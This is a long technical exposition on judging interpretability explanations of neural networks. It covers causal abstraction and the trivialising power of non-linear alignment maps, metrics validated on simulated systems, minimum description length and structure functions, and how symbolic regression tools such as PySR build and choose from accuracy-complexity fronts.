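An explanation tested by causal abstraction has two parts, the algorithm and the alignment map. Researchers usually describe the algorithm in detail and treat the map as part of the measuring equipment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the result meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, then some map gives any algorithm for the task a perfect IIA on any network that meets five conditions:

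1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding error. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

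The addition task roughly shows how the proof works. By the second condition, the activations at any layer identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover 2, 5 and 1 from them, compute *P* = 7 and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, that coordinate contains 9 and the algorithm's answer is 10. By the third condition, some activation makes the network answer 10, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates back into that activation. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes *X* + *Y*, because the map does the addition.

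Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. Geiger and colleagues recount that, in early accounts, a physical system carried out a computation if some mapping linked its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter conditions, because if the mapping can be loose enough, almost any object counts as carrying out almost any computation.

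The proof shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They used reversible neural networks as maps and made them more flexible by adding layers. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors, grouped into the first two and the last two, and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer stores the two comparisons in a usable form. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers. The most flexible map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

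They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% even for randomly initialised models of every size, which cannot solve the task and so do not meet the theorem's fifth condition.

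Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model at different points in training. The model starts to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | When IIA was perfect or nearly so |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | At every step, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | At most steps, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
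| Linear | Only in the fully trained model |

The top row alone contains no information about what the model learned, because the score is the same before and after training. The table as a whole shows that simpler and simpler maps are enough as training proceeds, which suggests that the model comes to represent the order of the names in a form that is easier to read and change.

This is strong evidence that the map's complexity belongs on the complexity axis. A one-line algorithm with an eight-layer map is a more complex explanation than the same algorithm with a linear map, so a report should not plot the two at the same point. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they expect researchers who give up linear maps to end up studying the trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. They compare this to an older, unresolved debate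 about how complex a probe should be.

Even linear maps can differ greatly in their number of free parameters. Choosing one direction in a space of 768 activations takes 767 parameters, while choosing a 256-dimensional subspace takes 256 × 512 = 131,072. A report that describes both as "linear" leaves out this 171-fold difference.

### The defence of linear maps

Many researchers prefer to avoid the trade-off by allowing only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. A long line of work suggests that networks store much of their information in linear form. If that is right, a linear map loses little and rules out the worst cases.

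Some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle fits inside a plane, so a linear map with two dimensions can pick it out. They also cite recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but this does not show that language models do the same.

The Pythia results offer some support for linear maps too, because the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even this map may itself have learned part of the task.

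Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) raise a harder objection in *Parasite Features*. They show that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in the network, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Their thought experiment starts with an English model that has a direction controlling whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behavior.

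Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the swap goes wrong. Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" is then (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (2, −1), so they differ by (4, 0), entirely in the gender neuron. If the alignment map uses a direction halfway between the two axes, the part of the difference along that direction is (2, 2). Adding it to the first sentence gives (0, 1). The number value has changed from −1 to 1, so the model now continues with "are". The model appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

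Sutter and colleagues also found such spurious features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation has to predict the results of swaps, but that predicting them doesn't guarantee the explanation is faithful, even with linear maps.

Restricting the map therefore helps, but researchers also need to check what it has learned, by testing it on new material and comparing the result with a baseline. In the 2025 experiments, non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from training, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a linear map, measures how well swaps work in randomly chosen subspaces as a baseline, and reports only the margin by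 which the learned subspace does better. A frontier report could do the same at each level of map complexity, with a randomly initialised network as a further baseline. An eight-layer map that scores 100% on both the trained and the random network would then have a margin of zero.

### Testing the accuracy measures

IIA is one of many ways to score an explanation. Researchers can rarely check a score against the truth because they do not know what a trained network is doing. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore used ten simulated systems for which scientists already agree on the right high-level explanation. One is a box of moving particles, explained by a gas law. Others include predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s computer chip and a transformer that a compiler built to sort numbers. For each system,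 the team also made explanations it knew were wrong.

They then tested over thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics compare outputs under normal conditions, as the correctness score in the airplane example does. Functional metrics compare how outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational metrics compare what the internal states contain, and include the accuracy of probes. Causal metrics compare the effects of interventions. Only the causal family reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics assigned high errors to correct explanations, and some others failed to detect many of the incorrect ones.

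The causal metrics also differed from one another. The team built six small tests in which a wrong explanation either matches the system under normal conditions or fails only under particular interventions. They ran each test 100 times and checked whether each metric gave significantly different scores to the right and wrong explanations. The table compares IIA with their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, with and without a check on variables that the explanation leaves out.

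| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | Causal Abstraction Error without the check | Causal Abstraction Error with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the outcome | missed | missed | detected |
| Omits a backup path | missed | missed | detected |
| Wrong value for an intermediate variable | missed | detected | detected |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | detected | detected | detected |
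| Wrong rule for states that never normally occur | detected | detected | detected |
| Wrong causal direction | missed | detected | detected |

The third flaw shows a basic limit of swapping. The system doubles its input and adds 3. The wrong explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3, so its outputs are always right. If the source input is 5, the system's intermediate value is 10 and the explanation's is 15, and after a swap both give 13. IIA cannot expose the error, because the system and the explanation each copy their own intermediate value. As *PLOT* (2026) notes, a swap requires only a place to intervene, and the researcher need not specify which activation stands for which value. Setting the intermediate value to 6 in both exposes the error, because the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

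The Causal Abstraction Error works in this second way. The tester picks one or more variables of the explanation at random and sets them to random values. The abstraction map says which low-level states correspond to those values, and the tester picks one of these states and imposes it on the system. Both then run, and the map translates the system's result into the explanation's terms:

Causal Abstraction Error = average of *D*(explanation's result, translated result of the system)

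*D* measures the distance between the two results, and the score averages this distance over many random interventions and background conditions. A score of zero means the two results always match. Méloux and colleagues also define a version that starts from a random low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. Both versions assign zero error to the same explanations, but their scores for other explanations can differ.

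The added check tests unmapped variables, the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Leaving a variable out implies that it does not matter, which can be false. In the test with the backup path, the explanation is that *X* determines *M* and *M* determines *Y*, while two other variables, *a* and *b*, do nothing. In the flawed case, *Y* also switches on when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on. That combination never occurs under normal conditions, so the extra path stays hidden until someone changes *a* or *b*. The check therefore overwrites unmapped variables with random values in some trials. According to the explanation, this should have no effect, so any change in the result adds to the error.

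Language models have hidden paths of this kind, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. The check matters most at the simple end of a frontier, because small explanations leave out the most.

For most of the systems, 30 random interventions were enough for the test to detect a wrong explanation almost every time. Rare errors take more interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, the number needed is proportional to 1/*p*, so an error that affects one case in 10,000 would take tens of thousands.

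The evidence for the new metric has some gaps. Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the tests, and they chose the six flaws to show what causal metrics should catch. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have unmapped variables, so the case for checking these variables depends mainly on those two systems and the small tests. The check can also count against a correct explanation by pushing the system into states it never normally reaches. In the test with unreachable states, this made it harder to tell the right explanation from the wrong one.

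Using the metric on a trained language model would be harder still. The benchmark's only transformer came from a compiler, so the team knew what every part was for. To compute the Causal Abstraction Error, a researcher must know which activations correspond to each value of a variable, whereas IIA only requires copying activations from one run to another. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently complex map could still pass their test, so a report that uses the Causal Abstraction Error would have to state the map's complexity.

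## Measuring complexity with description length

A frontier requires a common unit of complexity for algorithms, alignment maps and circuits, and minimum description length measures all three in bits. An explanation's complexity is the number of bits needed to write it down, and its inaccuracy is the number of bits needed to correct its errors.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, who wanted a way to choose between statistical models. Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov complexity, a 1960s theory that defines the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that prints it.

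### The two-part code

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver what a network answers on a list of inputs that both of them have. The sender could spell out every answer. If the answers follow a pattern, it is cheaper to describe the pattern and then list the exceptions. For an explanation *E*, the total cost is:

total = *L*(*E*) + *L*(behaviour | *E*)

*L*(*E*) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and *L*(behaviour | *E*) is the number needed to correct its errors. Rissanen's rule is to choose the explanation with the lowest total. Grünwald illustrates this by fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most of the points. A polynomial with enough terms passes through all of them but takes many bits to state. A curve of intermediate complexity usually has the lowest total.

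The price of a correction comes from a link between codes and probabilities. A receiver has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. For three symbols, one such code is 0, 10 and 11. Short codewords are scarce, because giving one symbol the codeword 0 means that every other codeword must start with 1. In general, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords can't exceed 1, and here it is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4. These terms behave like probabilities, so every code corresponds to a probability distribution:

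*L*(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(*x*)

An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. If an explanation gives the network's actual answer a probability of 0.9, the correction takes 0.15 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if the probability is 0.01. Grünwald argues that this is the only reasonable way to measure corrections. With any other measure, the rule in some cases selects a wrong hypothesis over the true one, however much data comes in.

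### A worked example

Here is an invented example with four explanations of one behaviour:

| Explanation | Bits to state | Correction bits per input | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 10,000 inputs | Total for 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.10 | 150 | 1,050 | 10,050 |
| D | 150 | 0.08 | 230 | 950 | 8,150 |
| B | 200 | 0.04 | 240 | 600 | 4,200 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

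If the behaviour is a yes-or-no answer, these correction costs correspond to errors on about 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.09% of inputs.

A and B have the same total description length when 50 + 0.10*n* = 200 + 0.04*n*, which happens at 2,500 inputs. B and C tie at about 26,700. The best explanation therefore depends on how many inputs it must cover. A gives the shortest total description below 2,500 inputs, B from there to about 26,700, and C beyond that.

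The same thing happens with real data. In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) scored every simple formula for the expansion rate of the universe. On 32 measurements from ageing galaxies, a five-symbol formula beat the seven-symbol standard equation by 7.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The two formulas behave almost identically over the range of the data, and the shorter one tends to score better when data are limited, so Desmond does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong.

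No number of inputs makes D the best choice, because it beats A only with more than 5,000 inputs and B only with fewer than 1,250. Yet no other explanation dominates D, since A is less accurate and B is larger. On a plot of correction cost against size, the straight line from A to B passes through 0.06 at 150 bits, and D lies above it at 0.08. Minimizing a weighted sum of size and error never selects a point above such a line, just as no fixed penalty per edge would select the 50-edge circuit.

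### Language as a prior

The explanation also needs a code, but it is much less clear which one to use. A code length is a negative log probability, so choosing a language for explanations amounts to choosing a prior, a judgement of how plausible each explanation is before anyone looks at the network.

Suppose a new language has a single symbol for an operation that D uses often, so that describing D takes 60 bits instead of 150. D then gives the shortest total description when the number of inputs is between 500 and 3,500, although neither D nor the network has changed. Shortening D's description by 90 bits has the same effect as multiplying its prior probability by 2⁹⁰.

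A theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. With enough data, that constant becomes negligible. But when an explanation is only a few hundred bits long, a constant of similar size could easily change the order of A, D and B.

Desmond gives an example from theories of inflation, a period of rapid expansion in the very early universe. Only three measured quantities constrain these theories. With a code that gives every symbol the same number of bits, the top-ranked formula for the energy of the field behind inflation was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). This formula is short, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to follow from a sensible physical theory. He then used a code trained on a catalogue of published theories, so that familiar combinations of symbols had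 shorter descriptions. With the same data and available symbols, the top-ranked formula was θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ).

The length of a code also depends on what the receiver already knows. If the receiver has a numbered list of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, specifying which 26 of them form a circuit takes about 95 bits. Specifying 1,000 edges in a graph of the model with 32,491 edges takes about 6,400 bits. Measuring in bits puts heads and edges on one axis, which raw counts could not do. But these figures cover only the location of the circuit. A receiver without the network would also need the weights, and a receiver without technical training would need an explanation of what each part does.

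Later versions of the principle reduce the arbitrariness by measuring how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, such as light, to how strong it seems. Both have two adjustable parameters, so they are equally complex by parameter count. But when researchers generated small samples from one formula and fitted both to each sample, the other formula fitted better 67% of the time because it was more flexible.

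The same idea suggests judging alignment maps by what they can fit. A map that fits any algorithm to a randomly initialised network is very flexible, whatever its parameter count. But the refined measure works cleanly only for a limited number of well-behaved families of formulas. Circuits and programs don't form such families, so researchers who measure them in bits still have to choose a code.

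### Data from a network

Scientists usually have limited, noisy data, and penalizing longer model descriptions stops them from fitting the noise. But researchers studying a trained network can run it on as many inputs as their computing resources allow, and with fixed settings it gives the same output for the same input every time.

This undermines the two-part sum because the researcher now chooses the number of inputs. As that number grows, the explanation with the lowest sum becomes more detailed. Eventually it is the network itself, which needs no corrections but is what the researcher set out to explain. If the network's weights take 800 million bits to state, its sum falls below C's at about 80 billion inputs.

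*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, therefore keeps the two terms separate and looks for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a user-set threshold. This is a rate–distortion problem, a type of problem from lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits the sender may use, and the distortion is how far the receiver's copy may differ from the original.

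A threshold can select explanations that minimizing the sum would not. A reader who accepts at most 0.09 correction bits per input should choose D, since A is too inaccurate and B and C are larger. Repeating this for every threshold produces the whole frontier. Gauderis and colleagues ask for one threshold and return one explanation, whereas a frontier report would give the explanation for every threshold.

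Researchers can overfit an explanation even though the network's answers contain no noise, because they test it on a finite set of prompts. The explanation can fit peculiarities of that set, as the non-linear alignment maps did with particular names. Researchers also have to decide which inputs the explanation should cover and whether to test it on interventions.

Gauderis and colleagues also apply the threshold to each component, because matching the network's outputs does not identify its mechanism. The explanation must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild every component it covers to within the allowed error. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be an acceptable explanation of any component.

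### Compositional description length

Human explanations are hard to measure in bits directly. Gauderis and colleagues instead measure what someone would need in order to work the explanation out. Their compositional description length adds two costs:

- **Representation complexity** is the cost of describing each component and how the components connect.
- **Interpretation complexity** is the cost of translating the components into terms the reader understands.

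The explanation can be reconstructed from the components, the wiring and the translation, so their total length in bits is an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. The limit may be loose, so a lower total does not guarantee that the underlying explanation is simpler.

They illustrate representation complexity with a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter costs 8 bits, and each component or connecting wire costs 16. They compare three descriptions of the same function:

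| Description | Components and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with the colour part also reading a layer that feeds the animal part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate parts, with the colour part reading only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest and also the easiest to follow, because it separates the two tasks completely. It has fewer wires and parameters than the middle one, so it would be shorter however many bits each component, wire or parameter took. But if each component or wire took 75 bits, the description of the undivided block would be slightly shorter than the last one.

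Interpretation complexity includes the description length of the alignment map. At 8 bits per parameter, a linear map from 768 activations takes about 6,100 bits with one direction and just over a million with 256. Describing the algorithm as "Add the first two numbers, then add the third" would take a small fraction of either amount, so the map can account for most of the explanation's complexity.

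A shorter structural description can still be a worse explanation. If it replaces components that a linear map can read with components that need a non-linear one, the translation may lengthen by more than the structure shortens. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. But researchers would need to know what people find easier before they could build such a code, and the paper does not measure this. The paper relies partly on a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to humans, although the proofs do not assume it.

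### The best fit at each complexity

Kolmogorov proposed an idealised version of the accuracy–complexity frontier in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out its properties. The data are a string *x* of 0s and 1s, and an explanation is a set *S* of strings that includes *x*. A smaller set fits better because it leaves fewer possibilities. The structure function gives the best fit available at each level of complexity α:

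*h*(α) = the smallest log₂|*S*| among sets *S* that contain *x* and have *K*(*S*) ≤ α

Here |*S*| is the number of strings in the set, and *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists them. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* treats the complexity limit α as the counterpart of the rate in lossy compression.

Suppose a string *x* has 10,000 bits, of which 2,000 are 1s in no particular order. The set of all strings of that length is very simple to describe, but picking out *x* from it takes another 10,000 bits. Stating the number of 1s adds about 13 bits to the description and reduces the bits needed to pick out *x* to about 7,213. After that no pattern is left, so each further bit of description just records part of the string and saves only one bit. The curve bends where the description has captured the structure and further bits only record noise.

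The curve doesn't always have one clear bend. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, apart from small errors, it can take any shape in which each extra bit of description reduces the misfit by at least one bit. It may fall slowly for a long stretch and then drop suddenly. No weighted sum would choose the explanations on the slow stretch, just as none would choose D, and no one could predict the drop from the explanations before it.

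Such shapes may be rare in practice. The mathematician Leonid Levin doubted that strings with the most extreme late drops occur in the real world. Vereshchagin and Vitányi think late drops could be common when a complex process produces only a small sample. Networks can provide large samples, so this is a weak reason to expect late drops in circuit frontiers. But circuit researchers describe networks in a far narrower language than one that allows all possible programs, and that restriction can itself produce uneven curves.

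Nobody can compute the structure function in general. Finding *h*(α) requires knowing what every program of up to α bits prints, but some of these programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify which ones. A researcher could run them all in parallel and keep the best set found so far at each length. The estimates would never get worse and would eventually be right, but the researcher would never know when they were.

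A similar limit applies to the residual, the part of a network's behaviour that an explanation does not reproduce. A residual might look random because it has no pattern, or because nobody has found the pattern yet. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no procedure can steadily approach, from above or below, the number that would distinguish these cases. Researchers can measure a residual's size, but they can't generally certify that it contains nothing left to explain.

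A practical substitute is to measure complexity with a fixed compression program. De Rooij and Vitányi did this for small images and text in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. They measured complexity by compressed size and error by the difference from the original, and searched for Pareto-optimal versions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. The resulting approximate curves had some of the properties that the theory predicts. But compressed size is only an upper limit on complexity. For example, a general-purpose compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

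### Whether bits measure what people find simple

The program for π also shows why a short description may not help a human reader. Someone could memorise the program and still not be able to work out the thousandth digit by hand. Gauderis and colleagues treat complexity as relative to the reader, but acknowledge that standard measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. An engineer who knows a network's architecture may need only a list of heads, while a regulator may need several pages to understand the same circuit.

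This is a serious objection to treating bits as a measure of understanding. Researchers would need to test readers to find out whether a 150-bit explanation is easier to use than a 200-bit one. The objection is weaker against using bits to compare explanations. If researchers publish the code, anyone can recompute the totals, see which choices affect them and try assigning different numbers of bits. Researchers should also fix the code before they see the results because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who already knows the data can design a code that describes them in a single bit.

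The choice of code also affects the frontier less than it affects which explanation wins. When the new language cut D from 150 bits to 60, the winner changed for some numbers of inputs, but A, D, B and C all stayed on the frontier. Whether an explanation is dominated depends only on the order of the sizes, while the two-part sum depends on the exact differences. A code that raised D above 200 bits would remove it from the frontier, because B would then be both smaller and more accurate. Researchers could therefore compute the frontier under several reasonable codes and mark the explanations that appear on it every time.

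## How symbolic regression reports and selects equations

In ordinary regression, the researcher picks a formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers that make it fit the data best. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the formula. Symbolic regression programs usually return an accuracy–complexity frontier, which their users call a Pareto front, so the field has had to work out how to produce one and choose an equation from it.

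Most of these programs use a genetic algorithm. They start with a population of random formulas, discard those that fit badly, and make new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two formulas. Keeping only the formula with the smallest error is unreliable, because a long enough formula can pass through every data point and still predict new ones badly. Desmond describes the traditional solution as treating simplicity as a second objective and keeping the most accurate formula of each size.

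### PySR's table of equations

PySR is an open-source program with many users in astrophysics. It represents each formula as a tree with a node for every operator, variable and constant. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, so *x* × *x* + 3 has a complexity of five. The default measure of error, or loss, is the mean squared difference between the formula's predictions and the data.

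After a search, PySR prints a table of equations with the loss, complexity and score of each. An equation gets a row only if its loss is lower than that of every simpler equation. The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss for each added node, compared with the previous row:

score = −(log loss of this row − log loss of previous row) / (nodes in this row − nodes in previous row)

In the example on PySR's front page, the first row is a constant, with one node and a loss of 42.35. The second is *x*₀ × *x*₀, with three nodes and a loss of 3.44. The logarithm of the loss falls by 2.51 over two nodes, so the score is 1.26.

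PySR also marks one row as the selected equation. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the default rule picks the equation with the highest score among those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest loss. Users can instead select the equation with the highest score overall or the lowest loss, and they can make predictions with any row.

The score depends on which other equations the search has found. Suppose a five-node equation has a loss of 10 and the next equation in the table, with seven nodes, has a loss of 1. The seven-node equation scores 1.15. If the search also finds a six-node equation with a loss of 2, the seven-node equation's score drops to 0.69.

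### Five rules and five answers

Researchers often replace the default rule with their own. *LLM-PDESR* (2026), which uses a language model to propose equations, picks the simplest equation whose error is at most ten times the lowest. Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, pick what they call the knee, the simplest valid equation whose loss is within 10% of the lowest. Here is an invented front on which these rules and PySR's three options all disagree:

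| Nodes | Loss | Score | Rule that selects this equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | – | none |
| 3 | 12 | 0.80 | highest score |
| 5 | 9 | 0.14 | simplest within ten times the lowest loss |
| 9 | 1.45 | 0.46 | PySR's default |
| 12 | 1.08 | 0.10 | simplest within 10% of the lowest loss |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.03 | lowest loss |

Selection rules also disagree on real fronts. Behmer and colleagues fitted separate equations for 11 physical parameters, and the knee differed from PySR's default choice for eight of them. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) warns that ranking by score alone tends to favour equations that capture only the main influences on star formation.

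Some researchers also use criteria other than accuracy and complexity. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) collected equations from 25 runs of PySR and mostly followed the score, but in a few cases chose a more accurate equation. When several equations had similar accuracy and complexity but noticeably different shapes, it kept the one that looked most like the output of a neural network trained on the same problem. A reader who sees only the chosen equation won't know about the others with different shapes.

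Desmond objects that a front doesn't specify how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Users therefore choose by eye or by a rule of thumb, and he argues that this choice can radically change the result. The table above supports him, but his objection matters most to someone who needs a single equation.

He also objects that the complexity measure is largely arbitrary. Some programs count nodes, some measure tree depth, and others measure how strongly the formula curves. PySR lets users count a sine as two nodes if they consider it harder to interpret than a plus sign. Changing the measure can move equations onto or off the front.

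### Equations that match values but not slopes

The study by Behmer and colleagues is especially relevant to interpretability because they were explaining a model. The model is an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for computationally intensive simulations of how hydrogen gas absorbs light from distant quasars. They treated it as a black box and looked for equations that reproduced its output as one parameter varied and the others stayed fixed.

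For one parameter, the front contained 18 equations, ranging from one node with a loss of 31.7 to 20 nodes with a loss of 0.0024. The researchers capped the search at 20 nodes, and the knee equation had 18 to 20 nodes for eight of the 11 parameters, so the knee may reflect the cap rather than a natural bend in the curve. Since the emulator's output, like a neural network's, contains no noise, longer equations can keep reducing the error. Any cut-off based on the lowest loss therefore depends on how far the researchers let the search run.

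The equations also had a less visible problem. Astronomers want to know how much the output changes when a parameter changes, and an equation can predict the output well but get this slope wrong. Behmer and colleagues therefore measured:

slope error = median of |equation's slope / emulator's slope − 1|

One study took the median slope error over 48 length scales and called an equation faithful if that median was at most 0.25. The equation for the strength of black-hole feedback had an average prediction error of only 0.38% at high resolution, but its slope error was 0.771. When a search used too few iterations, the best-fitting equation for six of the 11 parameters did not contain the parameter.

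Five of the 11 knee equations were faithful when the search minimised only the error in predicted values, and nine were faithful when the researchers added the mismatch in slopes to the loss. They concede this is somewhat ad hoc, since the search then optimises much the same quantity as the test measures.

Allowing longer equations was a less reliable remedy. For one important parameter, raising the cap from 20 to 35 nodes reduced the slope error from 0.365 to 0.149, but only two of five runs with different random seeds met the threshold. When the loss included slopes, all five runs met it at 20 nodes. The slope-matching searches took about three times as long.

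The team also tried to fit one equation to six parameters at once. With a cap of 25 nodes, the equations reproduced the emulator's output but responded to the six parameters in only a few independent ways. Some parameters had nearly proportional effects, and weak effects had disappeared. With a cap of 100 nodes, the equations recovered about five of the six independent responses. An explanation at the simple end of a frontier can have low average error while ignoring some inputs, and a frontier that uses only average error would not reveal this.

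### What a search can miss

Desmond's third objection is that a random search may fail to find a good equation, and nobody knows how likely this is. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) avoid this problem by trying every formula up to a certain size. Their program generates every possible tree shape, fills in the nodes with every permitted combination of symbols, removes duplicates and fits the constants in each remaining formula.

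Eight building blocks and up to ten nodes allow about 168 million possible lists of symbols. Only 5.2 million are valid formulas, of which 134,234 are distinct. A full search takes about 200 CPU-hours, and the time required grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

Desmond compares this program with five others on 100,000 noise-free data points from an unknown function of one variable. All of them found the best formulas with up to five nodes. At seven nodes, the exhaustive search found one that fitted almost perfectly:

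*y* = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(*x*²)

The two constants are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes this the standard normal distribution. With the exact constants, the mean squared error is 3 × 10⁻³³, which is zero to within the computer's precision.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | bell curve at 7 nodes |
| Operon | bell curve with unnecessary constants, at 11 nodes |
| PySR, DataModeler, FFX, QLattice | approximate formulas only |

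Bartlett and colleagues ran PySR and DataModeler for ten hours on 24 processor cores, and found the same results after five. They tested only one dataset, and they had built the winning program themselves. Still, the problem is simple and has a known answer, which four established programs failed to find.

PySR's front improves little beyond five nodes, so a scientist who saw only that front might reasonably conclude that longer formulas weren't worth pursuing. But the true front drops almost to zero at seven nodes. A published front shows the best equations the search found, so a flat stretch may mean either that nothing better exists or that the search failed to find it.

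The program's output may not show which of these happened. PySR shows only the equations that reach the front, so *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) could not determine whether PySR had generated the correct expression and then discarded it, perhaps because its constants were poorly fitted.

### A description length for equations

Desmond's answer to the missing exchange rate is to apply the two-part code to formulas, with lengths in nats:

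*L* = −log 𝓛 + *k* log *n* + Σ log *c*ⱼ + Σ(½ log *I*ᵢ + log |*θ*ᵢ|) − (*p*/2) log 3

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| −log 𝓛 | The misfit. 𝓛 is the likelihood, the probability of the data according to the formula with its best-fitting constants |
| *k* log *n* | The structure. Each of the *k* nodes contains one of *n* different symbols, and naming a symbol takes log *n* nats |
| Σ log *c*ⱼ | Whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2*x* |
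| Σ(½ log *I*ᵢ + log \|*θ*ᵢ\|) − (*p*/2) log 3 | The values of the *p* fitted constants *θ*ᵢ |

The last row comes from deciding how precisely to state each constant. Stating *θ* in steps of size Δ takes log(|*θ*|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for the sign. Larger steps take fewer nats, but rounding then worsens the fit by an average of *I*Δ²/24, where *I* measures how quickly the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value. The sum of the nats and this loss of fit is smallest when Δ = √(12/*I*), and substituting this Δ into the number of nats, including the sign, gives the expression in the table. A constant that must be stated precisely to fit the data therefore adds more to the total.

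Like any description length, the total depends on the choice of symbols. If tangent is one of them, tan *x* has two nodes and two different symbols, so describing its structure takes 1.4 nats. Without tangent, the same function is sin *x* / cos *x*, which has five nodes and four different symbols and takes 6.9 nats. Desmond's method makes the arbitrary part of the complexity measure explicit but does not remove it.

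### The expansion of the universe

The Friedmann equation is the standard account of how fast the universe expands. In its simplest form, the square of the expansion rate is *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*x*³, where *x* is 1 plus the redshift. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object, and higher redshifts correspond to earlier times. Bartlett and colleagues compared the equation with every formula of up to ten nodes, both on the 32 galaxy measurements from the earlier example and on 1,590 exploding stars.

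| Data | Formula | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | *θ*₀*x*² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Galaxies | *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*x*³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | *θ*₀*x*^*x* | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*x*³ | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

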